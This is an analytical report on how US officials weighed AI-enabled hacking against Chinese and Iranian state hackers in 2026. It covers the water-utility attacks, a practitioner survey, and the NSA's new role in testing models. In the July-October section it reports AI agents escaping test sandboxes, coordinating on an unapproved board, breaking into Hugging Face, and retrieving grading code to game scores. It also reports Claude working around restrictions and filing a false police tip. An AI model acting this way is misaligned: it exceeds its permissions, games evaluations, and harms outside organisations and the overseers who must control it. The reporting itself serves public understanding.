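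Even with so little detail, the case went beyond the extortion of August 2025, in which a criminal used Claude to scan for weak points and steal files. The criminals Google discovered had used AI to develop an attack on a flaw that had no patch. Anthropic had shown in April that AI could do this when used by its developer, and Joyce's testimony was the first public evidence that criminals were doing it too. Earlier exploits of this kind may have gone undetected or unreported.

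Andy Ogles, the Republican who chaired the hearing, said that advanced models were "already reshaping the threat landscape" and that the government could not be the last to understand them, but he did not say they had overtaken China as a threat. Lawmakers at the hearing repeatedly asked about China, mostly because they feared that cheap Chinese AI models would spread through American software and infrastructure.

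Joyce told lawmakers that Chinese hackers had already shown they could get into critical infrastructure, and that this made leadership in AI a security matter. Another witness, Chris Meserole, heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers. He warned that foreigners could copy American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, and then use the copied abilities against American infrastructure.

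The Five Eyes alliance also warned in June that frontier AI could transform both attack and defence in cyberspace within months rather than years. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports the warning as a forecast about technology, with no comparison to any state. Martin also notes that China's top intelligence official had expressed similar concerns, so Beijing apparently saw American AI as a threat too.

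### How much of the alarm was justified

More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives thought the government had overestimated Mythos in particular. In a letter to the administration that month, they called Anthropic's Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks", KIRO 7 reported. Many said they regularly used other models, including open-source ones, for security work.

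The signatories wanted the administration to lift its restrictions on Anthropic, so they had a reason to play down how unusual the model was. If many models can do nearly what Mythos does, restricting one company achieves little, but the danger is more widespread. The letter is therefore a good argument against the restrictions but gives officials little reason to be less alarmed. It also did not address the tests on classified systems.

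AISI's figures support the signatories on the narrower point. By July, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* names GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both from Chinese developers, among the open models that matched older closed ones. Users can easily remove the safeguards from such models. But AISI cautioned that the finding did not predict whether open models would repeat the recent jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

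Other specialists accepted that the models were powerful but doubted that they changed the nature of the problem. Mohammad Ahmad took this view in an article summarised in WVU E-News' *Mythos AI is a cybersecurity threat but it doesn't rewrite the rules* (2026). Jack Cable, a former CISA adviser who now runs a security company, told the House subcommittee that AI had not created new categories of flaws but had greatly increased the speed and scale at which people could introduce, find and exploit them. He proposed writing safer software from the start instead of relying on repairs.

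The Frontier Model Forum and AISI also disagreed about whether Mythos was a surprise. The Forum, which represents developers, said in testimony published as *The AI Security Landscape* that frontier capabilities "remain on trend", though it also said they posed credible risks to critical infrastructure. AISI had found that capabilities were ahead of its own trend line. The Forum might be expected to prefer a story of steady progress, while AISI had at least published its forecasts before the models beat them. Even if the Forum was right, a power company would have had only months to prepare for the next model.

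Attackers' behaviour is a better test of the alarm than any of these forecasts, and for several months it supported the sceptics. Between the Five Eyes warning and late September, software makers issued patches at record rates, but observers had not seen a comparable rise in attacks. The patches are consistent with Anthropic's claim that AI was finding many flaws, and they suggest that defenders had used some of their head start.

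That changed in the autumn. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers combined ready-made hacking software with cheap open models or resold access to commercial ones. Unlike the newly discovered flaws that had made Mythos famous, the weaknesses they used were all already known, the NCSC said, but attackers could now exploit them faster and at lower cost.

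## July to October 2026: AI agents break in, states keep hacking, and officials disagree

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had broken into another company during a test, without orders from any government. Six days later hackers who were probably working for Iran began locking American water utilities out of their own controls, in attacks that did not depend on AI. People who wanted to rank AI as the leading cyber threat could cite the first case, while those who wanted to keep hostile states at the top could cite the second.

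### The Hugging Face break-in

While OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, the agents escaped their isolated environments, coordinated through an unapproved message board, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its August 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that about 1,200 agents had communicated on the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mostly to be trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test, rather than to steal the answers.

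On 19 July, five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). Retrieving the grading code fits METR's finding, because the code shows how a test awards points.

Motive matters for ranking the threat. Analysts can reasonably guess why Chinese hackers would want access to a power company in Guam, and so which networks they might enter next. An agent pursuing a test score has no adversary, so its next victim could be any organisation that holds something useful. But it has no reason to save its access for a war.

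The 700 agents were copies of software, and many may have repeated one another's work, so the attack was probably not equivalent to one by 700 skilled people. Still, one company had unintentionally put hundreds of agents on a target.

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI* (2026).

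Other developers had similar incidents. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) lists several cases from July and August in which advanced models broke through the limits set for them and acted against real systems. Anthropic disclosed three such incidents on 30 July, all from its own hacking tests. WIRED reported in August that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had also escaped containment. Nothing suggests that Beijing wanted Kimi K3 to escape, so the case belongs with unauthorised agent action rather than Chinese hacking.

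Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also caution that the companies' reports varied in detail and rigour, and that outsiders would need to see the test instructions to tell a model's misbehaviour from a badly written task. An agent told to break into things, with unclear instructions about where to stop, is weaker evidence of danger than one that starts hacking in the middle of office work.

### Claude on real websites

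Anthropic's next disclosures partly resolve that doubt. In early September it reported a fourth incident in which one of its models had broken into other organisations' systems. On 9 October it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which covered the company's everyday use of Claude as well as its tests. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

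In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the tip, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal, and a false tip in a spam folder is far less serious than a disabled power station. The two months it took Anthropic to learn what Claude had done are more worrying, because Anthropic makes the model and was running it. A company that rents a model would probably take longer to notice.

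The company then suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It could make that decision itself, whereas no American official can order Chinese hackers to stop.

### The attacks on water utilities

The government had warned of the other set of attacks in April, when seven federal agencies reported that hackers affiliated with Iran were tampering with programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run pumps, valves and similar equipment. The agencies updated the warning on 22 July. According to the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the hackers looked for controllers that anyone could reach over the internet. At one victim they loaded a file that left the equipment running but overrode the instructions that kept it within safe limits. In some cases they also disabled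 alarms and automatic shutdowns so that operators would not know anything was wrong. The agencies thought the hackers wanted to cause disruption and were probably responding to Iran's war with the United States and Israel.

The new wave began on 27 July and hit more than 30 municipal systems in Minnesota. By 4 August, sources had told ABC News of possible intrusions in at least a dozen states (*At least 12 states face cyberattacks on their water systems, sources say*, 2026). CISA later counted more than 100 internet-exposed water and wastewater systems that hackers had targeted in July.

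The attacks did limited damage. The hackers changed passwords so that staff could no longer monitor or control their equipment, and some utilities had to run their plants by hand. The Record's *Cyberattacks on water systems expand to 12 states* reports that utilities told the FBI of flooding and a loss of pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes. A water authority in Clayton County, Georgia, temporarily lost part of its service and told customers to boil their water until tests showed it was safe.

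Most victims seem to have suffered much less. Minnesota's IT agency called a community "impacted" once investigators had confirmed malicious activity in its water technology, whether or not its water supply had failed, according to Fortune (2026). Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI official, said in PBS's *What we know about the cyberattacks on water systems in 7 states* that the attackers had been disruptive in "a very small number of cases". CISA reported no significant disruption, and the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI wrote in *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States* that officials had found no evidence of unsafe drinking water.

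The US government did not formally accuse Iran of the Minnesota attacks. Its intelligence agencies assessed that Iran was likely responsible but had not reached a definite conclusion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Kaiser said she "would be shocked" if it was anyone else, partly because the agencies had described the same kind of attack only a week earlier.

AI probably played a small part at most. It might have saved the hackers some time, but they could have managed without it. The trade magazine CPO Magazine, in *CISA: A Coordinated Cyber Attack by Suspected Iranian Hackers Affected Over 100 Water Systems*, paraphrases CISA as saying that such attackers frequently use AI tools to write malicious scripts, but this concerns their general habits more than any particular utility. The seven agencies did not mention AI in their technical account of the earlier Iranian attacks.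 SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) found nothing new in the technique. Many of the controllers were connected straight to a cellular modem, often with a weak or factory-set password.

| | AI agents | Water-system hackers |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the targets | The agents themselves | People, probably linked to Iran |
| Apparent aim | To do well in a test or finish a task | To disrupt services |
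| Known harm | Break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere, a false police tip | Lost pressure, flooding, boil-water notices, plants run by hand |
| Role of AI | Did the work | Minor and not necessary |
| Quickest remedy | The developer restricts the agents | Utilities take controllers off the internet |

The water attacks made Iran, as well as AI, a rival to China for the top place. China's Volt Typhoon hackers were far more skilled and had been inside water utilities for years, but nobody had seen them disrupt anything. The hackers of July 2026 used crude methods but did cause disruption, and they did so in the middle of a war. An official who ranked states by skill would still have put China first that summer, but one who ranked them by what they were doing to Americans might well have chosen Iran.

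### The case for putting AI first

AI companies made much of the public case for treating AI as the most urgent danger. On 27 August more than 100 people, including the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other organisations, published an open letter. They warned of a "limited window" to strengthen defences before attackers used AI against targets such as hospitals and technology firms, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026). Some of their companies sell AI for cyber defence, so they stood to gain from the warning. But the letter also amounted to an admission that their own products would soon be dangerous in the wrong hands. By then, agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had already broken into other people's systems.

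The best argument for their view is the speed at which AI is improving. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that the hacking ability of AI models was doubling roughly every few months. China's hacking force took decades to build and cannot grow that fast. Defenders need time to repair software, and a small water utility may need years. AI could therefore go from a smaller threat than China to a larger one before the government finishes its next budget.

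A related argument is that weaker attackers gain the most from a capable model, because they had few skilled hackers before. The hackers behind the water attacks were willing to disrupt civilian services, but they seem to have been limited because they could reach only badly exposed equipment. If AI let them reach better-protected equipment, the next wave could be much worse. At the Aspen Security Forum in July, Anja Manuel of the Aspen Strategy Group told Bloomberg that the world was entering an era of "extreme cyberwarfare enabled by AI". The Aspen Security Forum's *The Weekly Leaf* (2026) reprinted the headline beside another about officials' alarm at China's technological advance.

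Another reason, though weaker than it looks, is that Washington can deter Beijing with threats but can't deter an agent that way. An agent usually has a developer, and developers respond to lawsuits, regulators and bad publicity. Anthropic suspended internet access faster than Beijing has made any concession to Washington on hacking.

The argument is more convincing for open-weight models, because no developer can recall them or switch them off. If an agent built on such a model misbehaves, the person running it may be unknown, careless or on another continent. The danger from agents without state backing therefore depends a good deal on how capable open models become.

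Over the summer, more than 1,000 researchers and engineers at leading AI developers signed another letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote its warning that AI development could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". If that is right, comparing AI with Chinese hackers understates the problem, because AI, unlike hackers, could escape the control of every government at once.

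Nearly all of this is about the future. By October, AI agents had broken into real organisations without anyone's permission, but the worst physical effects of the summer came from people who had found unprotected controllers on the internet.

### The case for keeping states first

Several officials made roughly that point in early August, the week after the water attacks began, at Black Hat, a large security conference in Las Vegas. "The immediate challenge is not runaway AI," said Jonathon Ellison of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, as Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported. He wanted organisations to become resilient enough for a faster environment while they still had old weaknesses. The officials acknowledged that AI was making hacking easier and could soon make it more destructive, but hackers could get into many businesses and agencies without it.

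The panel discussed recovery at least as much as prevention. Michael Duffy, the federal government's acting chief information security officer, said that "things will go down" and that organisations should decide which systems they must keep running. CISA had just started CI Fortify, a programme that asks operators of critical infrastructure to prepare to work offline. The idea came from Australia, and Canada was asking its own operators to identify the minimum they needed to keep running.

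Ellison didn't quite say to worry about states before AI, though people often cite the remark in support of that view. The panel put resilience first, and a utility that can run its pumps by hand will cope equally well with Iranian hackers, Chinese hackers and a stray AI agent. The officials were arguing about what to do, and the attacker's identity makes little difference to that.

Joseph Alm, an assistant secretary at the Department of Homeland Security and a member of the panel, did name a greatest risk when he explained why the administration did not want to regulate what advanced models can do. He warned against increasing "the greatest risk, which is that we lose leadership in AI" and leave others to shape the future. He also wanted enough guardrails to avoid "immense danger". Alm did not mention China in the remarks that Cybersecurity Dive reported, but China is the only close competitor,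 so he was placing the AI rivalry above the dangers of the models themselves. His remarks support the view that concerns about AI and China had merged more than they support ranking either one first.

Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, made a similar argument at a conference on 10 September. He said AI "hasn't created a new set of problems" but had "dragged to the surface" ones that had existed for decades because organisations neglected basic security. Officials from the FBI and CISA said much the same that week, Starks (2026) reports in *Governments 'buying time' in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*. Cairncross's call in October for closer work with industry, by contrast, was partly about China.

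Cairncross was right that AI only exposes old flaws, but that doesn't mean the danger is unchanged, because a flaw does little harm while nobody knows about it. Anthropic's Mythos model found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, which became dangerous only when someone, or something, could find it. If AI exposes thousands of such flaws, the risk has gone up. Cairncross seemed to accept this, since the United States and its allies would not need to be "buying time" for their systems to become more secure, as he put it, if the danger had not changed. He also said that a country that fell behind would struggle to catch up.

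The fullest argument for keeping China first came from the Council on Foreign Relations that month. In *The Cyber Gap*, Ferren, Segal and Doshi write that American infrastructure "has never been at greater risk" and name two causes, China and American neglect, but not AI. They write that AI has "injected new urgency" into an existing competition because models can find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them, though models can also help repair software at scale. They estimate that the United States leads China in AI by only months.

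They base their case on the intent and access China already has. It has spent a decade getting into water, energy, telecoms and transport networks, and they believe it plans to use that access to gain leverage in peacetime and cause havoc in a war. American attempts at deterrence have not changed China's behaviour, and cyber operations against it have interrupted individual campaigns without much reducing its capacity. They recommend that the government punish China through cyber operations and sanctions, make software vendors liable for insecure products, require large technology companies to share information about Chinese campaigns, and rebuild the federal agencies that do this work.

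Ferren and colleagues make a strong case about the present. Chinese hackers may already hold working passwords to a power company, whereas an AI agent has to find its own way in. The case is weaker on whether China will use its access. Beijing has held some of this access for years without disrupting anything, and it has good reasons not to start, including its trade with the United States and the risk of war. Ferren and colleagues are describing a very large harm of uncertain likelihood, and the people who rank AI first are doing the same in a different way.

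Several of their remedies, such as secure software and minimum standards for utilities, would also protect against Iran, criminals and stray AI agents. *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) reports that support for stricter oversight and more funding of water utilities was growing after the July attacks. The ranking matters more for sanctions and offensive operations, which must target a hostile government, and for rules on testing and containing AI models, which must apply to a developer.

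The officials disagreed less than the commentary suggested. None of those at Black Hat or the September conference is on record as saying that AI had overtaken China as a threat. They differed mostly in emphasis. Ellison played down the fear of runaway AI, Alm warned about losing the race, and Cairncross wanted time to fix old software.

### Can a multiplier be ranked?

A third view is that it makes no sense to rank AI beside China, because AI is a tool that makes every attacker more effective. The FBI took roughly this position in its September cyber strategy, and Defense One had described the March threat assessment in similar terms.

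To test the idea with invented numbers, suppose that Chinese hackers would do 10 units of harm a year without AI and criminals would do 6. If AI doubles the harm from both, China does 20 and criminals do 12, so the order stays the same. The third view then works well, and officials can keep their list of adversaries as it is and worry more about everyone on it.

But AI may not help everyone equally. Suppose it multiplies the harm from China by only 1.5, because China's hackers were already skilled, and the harm from criminals by 4. Then the harm is 15 from China and 24 from criminals, so criminals rank above China.

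| Invented units of harm | Without AI | AI doubles both | AI multiplies by 1.5 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Criminals | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Total | 16 | 32 | 39 |
| Harm that would disappear without AI | 0 | 16 | 23 |

With these starting figures, criminals overtake China when their multiplier is more than about 1.67 times China's (10 divided by 6). The real starting figures and multipliers are unknown, but the example shows that calling AI a multiplier doesn't settle how the actors rank. Officials would need to know who gains most from AI, and the argument about spreading skill gives some reason to think that weaker attackers do.

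The bottom row shows that AI can be compared with an actor. Removing AI would eliminate 16 units of harm in the first case and 23 in the second, while removing China would eliminate 20 and 15. By that standard, China is the bigger problem in the first case and AI in the second. The comparison is awkward because harm done by Chinese hackers using AI counts on both sides.

The multiplier view has two other gaps. First, defenders also use AI, and if they use it better than attackers do, some multipliers could fall below one. Second, a multiplier can't account for harm from unauthorised agent action, because there is no attacker whose threat it could increase. No hostile state or criminal was behind OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face. Such harm would need its own row in the table, which is close to what people who rank AI separately have been asking for. This third view is therefore right about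 AI-enabled attacks, but it leaves out the kind of event that made AI so prominent in July.

### What national security practitioners thought

The best available evidence about the wider profession is a survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. They invited 350 people, and 111 completed it. Of these, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. Among those with government experience, 47% had served in the defence department, 21% in an intelligence agency and 6% in the FBI. Each respondent answered more than 70 questions on subjects including threats, timelines, warfare and policy.

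Asked to choose the three greatest threats from AI to national security, 72% of the practitioners included adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons. Automated disinformation came next with 51%. Security flaws in AI systems and the gradual handover of human decisions to AI each got 39%.

The median respondent gave a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, and 87% put the chance at 10% or more. Estimates varied widely, with the middle half running from 15% to 75%. Only 39% had put the gradual loss of human agency among their top three threats, which looks low beside those probabilities. Perhaps many expected AI to slip out of control in ways that would do little damage, or perhaps they understood "outside human control" loosely.

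On hacking, 52% of respondents rated AI's help in finding and exploiting flaws as a critical risk, and another 38% rated it high. 59% named slow response, the most common complaint about American defences. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one respondent wrote.

The survey has several limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. They recruited through their professional networks and asked participants to suggest others, so people who already thought AI important were probably more likely to take part. More than 93% of participants had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, but only 16% listed cybersecurity as a main area of expertise. The answer options always appeared in the same order, which may have favoured those near the top. "Adversarial misuse" was very broad, covering everything from germs to malware, and broad options tend to attract votes. The Future of Life Institute,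 which supported the survey, has campaigned for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

The researchers collected answers from 30 April to 15 July 2026, starting after Anthropic had announced Mythos and ending six days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Respondents might have ranked unauthorised action by agents higher a month later.

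The questionnaire asked people to rank threats from AI against one another. It did not ask them to compare AI as a whole with China, so it cannot show which one practitioners considered the greater threat. A majority of respondents (54%) thought AI would increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China. But some doubted that competition between great powers was the most important threat, and one thought the contest would be decided by whose models other countries' governments and armies came to depend on.

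## June to December 2026: security agencies are put in charge of AI

Between June and December 2026, while officials argued over how the threat from AI compared with that from hostile states, the White House gave the most important jobs in dealing with AI to the NSA and then to the DNI. The civilian bodies that had tested AI models and warned companies about software flaws got smaller roles.

### The executive order of 2 June

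President Trump was due to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity in May but backed out hours before the ceremony. The version he rejected would have asked developers to give the government 90 days with a new model. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, and said he didn't want to get in the way of that lead, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). The order he signed on 2 June cut the period to 30 days. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI who had reportedly led the opposition to the first version, said companies could now take part without delaying their releases.

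Trump wanted less scrutiny of American models so that they would stay ahead of Chinese ones. Rivalry with China therefore weakened the government's first major response to Mythos, the Anthropic model that had alarmed officials in April.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack and to set a threshold. A model that reaches the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days and help choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who also get the model early. The 30 days end when those partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does.

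Developers can choose whether to give access, but they can't opt out of being assessed. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out in a post quoted by Breaking Defense that the NSA applies the label using a test that developers can't see or contest. The order attaches no legal duties to the label, so how much it matters depends on how the government uses it.

| Office | Main jobs under the order |
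|---|---|
| NSA | Decides which models are "covered"; helps design the test and the access framework |
| Treasury | Leads a clearinghouse for software flaws; helps design the test and the framework |
| CISA | Issues security directives to civilian agencies; helps hospitals, banks and utilities get AI tools; helps with the test, framework and clearinghouse |
| National Cyber Director | Advises on most of this work |
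| Commerce Department | Advises on the test and framework through its standards agency, NIST |
| Justice Department | Gives priority to prosecuting people who use AI to hack |

The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for flaws, check any that are found and decide which patches should go out first. In May, Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* reported that a draft order put the Treasury in charge, with help from CISA, the NSA and the White House. The signed order kept that arrangement, although CISA had until then been the central agency for warning about exploitable flaws. The Treasury knows the banks well but has much less experience with water plants. It did not specifically request money to run the clearinghouse in fiscal 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

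The order is mostly a response to AI-enabled attacks. It names no foreign country, but refers to "adversaries" who might steal American technology and to criminals who hack with AI. Its test measures how well a model can break into systems, not whether it would do so without being told. The Congressional Research Service saw the order as part of a wider shift from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to protecting systems against attack. Seven weeks after the order, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, in which agents attacked without being told to.

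On 5 June Trump signed a companion memorandum, NSPM-11, to push the security agencies to adopt AI faster. It required them to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff and to ensure that the systems they adopted were "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The NSA thus became responsible for evaluating the new models in the same week that it came under pressure to adopt them.

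### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A much harsher measure followed on 12 June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for certain exports. The letter covered Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and applied to all foreigners, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

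An American company had reportedly told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Users could then find undiscovered flaws and write working code to exploit them. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and common to other models. The government published neither the letter nor its reasons. Some observers suspected a grudge, because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February after the company refused to relax limits on military uses of its models.

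Lutnick eased the controls on 26 June, letting a set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 but keeping Fable 5 restricted. He withdrew the controls entirely on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his post, which cited his department's "evaluation of the diversion risks now presented" by the two models. Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide again on 1 July, DW reported.

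Commerce based the toughest known action against an AI model in 2026 partly on a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, including China and Russia. On paper, the action was therefore a measure against foreign spies, not a finding that the models were dangerous in themselves.

But the rule is a poor fit for the action. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreigner regardless of country. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, Commerce had told companies that letting someone use software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate such use, which suggests that it could not already do so. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter. Those Canadians could not use Fable 5 for almost three weeks, while the same department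 was approving sales of advanced Nvidia chips to China.

A worldwide ban makes more sense if officials were worried about the models' hacking ability, no matter who used it, and relied on the most readily available law. In that case, the reference to Chinese and Russian intelligence reflects the legal powers officials had more than their reasons for the ban.

### Licensing, or a voluntary programme?

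On the day Lutnick eased the controls, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 and released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said it did so at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restriction "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

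These two cases persuaded people on both the left and the right that the United States had begun to license AI models. The liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government's steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does, because the government now decides which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. On the day of the GPT-5.6 announcement, the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) similarly described a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Axios' *AI+ Government* instead used the term "shadow AI policy" for case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

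The administration denies this, saying that participation is voluntary and gives the government no authority to delay or prevent a release, according to CADE's *White House finalises voluntary AI hacking tests for frontier models*. The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security published a legal argument supporting the administration's position, noting that the order invokes no statute that would allow compulsory licensing and predicting that courts would quickly stop any attempt to impose it.

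The denial is accurate about the order but not about what happened in June. Commerce imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic under a different law, ten days after Trump signed the order. OpenAI, which had seen a competitor suffer for not anticipating such a request, then agreed to one. Even without a legal duty, a company has reason to ask permission if it believes it could lose a model by releasing it without permission. The prediction about the courts may well be right, but a lawsuit takes months, and Anthropic got its models back in less than three weeks.

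Critics who fear over-regulation can also point to the uncertainty about what Commerce meant. Mayer Brown warned that if using a model remotely counts as an export, any company selling cloud AI services might need licences for its foreign customers, or even for foreign employees who maintain its systems. The firm also suggested a narrower reading, in which Commerce wanted only to stop dangerous help with hacking. Companies would know which reading was correct if Commerce published a rule with technical thresholds.

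The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict such models, with disclosure and court review. It mainly objects to one person holding the power in secret. For example, it says the White House could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democrats. There is no evidence that anyone has done this, but nothing in the order would prevent it.

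### The NSA wants "all the models"

The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said at a conference in August that the agency wants "access to all the models," according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. He didn't say which companies were cooperating or whether any had yet handed over an unreleased model.

Kosiba's remark was at least as much about getting better tools as about alarm over AI. The NSA was already using a version of Mythos experimentally. Current and former officials told the New York Times that the agency was using it to test the defences of American military networks and checking how well it could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Parts of the NSA briefly lost access to Mythos 5 during the export-control dispute because of a measure that Commerce had justified partly by the threat from foreign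 intelligence services.

This makes it hard to say whether the NSA's new duties detract from its work on China. An analyst who spends a month learning what a model can do to a simulated network may be testing the model to protect the public, preparing to use it against Beijing, or both.

In early August the White House told developers that the programme would not cover open-weight models. This is a large gap, because nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, so an early look would be more useful for these models than for closed ones.

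By December, the NSA was reportedly doing much more than the order describes. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) wrote that the agency sometimes slows unreleased models and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several". He compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime", though he approved of it. He didn't name the models or his sources, so outsiders can't check how often this happened or whether a company could have refused.

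His main example concerned encryption, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and private messages secret. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on problems that might help to break it. The administration asked them to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic said they had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

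*NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA denied reports that it had asked for a pause. VandeHei had attributed the request to the Trump administration, so both accounts could be true if another office made it. The denial is harder to reconcile with VandeHei's broader claim that the agency slows some models.

### What was left for Commerce and CISA

Before June, the government's main tester of AI models was the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), known under Biden as the AI Safety Institute. In May it announced expanded agreements with developers, who often gave it models with safeguards reduced or removed so that it could see what the models could do. NIST (2026) said the agreements also allowed classified testing. The government therefore already had a civilian body that could do much of what the order called for.

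The order reduced CAISI's standing. K&L Gates' *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026) noted that NIST, CAISI's parent and the traditional home of AI benchmarks, now had only a consultative role. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) pointed out that an intelligence agency would make the final decision on each model. CAISI kept some role, since the developers took their news about encryption to it as well as to the NSA.

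The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. Republican Senator Ted Budd objected in a letter to the White House (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He supported the NSA's role but wanted CAISI to keep publishing, partly because it had exposed serious security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. American companies used those findings to decide which models to avoid. If the Journal's report is right, an effort to control information about dangerous American models also cut off a public source of warnings about Chinese ones.

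CISA's position was weaker still. It had been through heavy staff cuts, had no permanent director, and never replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025. It also had not received early access to Mythos when other agencies did. One industry source told Axios in May that the agency was "at the table, not in the game". Another source said its acting director, Nick Andersen, had joined early White House calls with technology companies about the new models but had little influence on the response.

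CISA, the civilian agency, fell out of favour for reasons that had little to do with AI or China. A source familiar with Trump's thinking told Axios that the president associates CISA with Chris Krebs, the former director who vouched for the security of the 2020 election. Some experts also doubted that CISA had protected infrastructure well even before the cuts. The NSA's role grew partly because CISA was out of favour and short of staff, so the White House would probably have turned to the NSA for help with any new cyber danger, including one from Beijing.

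The June order did give CISA significant duties, especially helping small utilities and rural hospitals get AI tools. This help may matter more to the public than the NSA's classified tests, because knowing that the NSA has tested a model does little for a water department that can't afford a security team.

### The unpublished framework

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework for giving the government early access to models, but it would not disclose the contents. An official said unclassified material was not necessarily something the government was "going to broadcast" to everyone, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went through the framework the next day with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation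 framework*. Uninvited companies did not learn what it contained.

Most allies apparently did not either. Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). In October, Conner was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the framework covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with other governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces are one critic's view. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release details.

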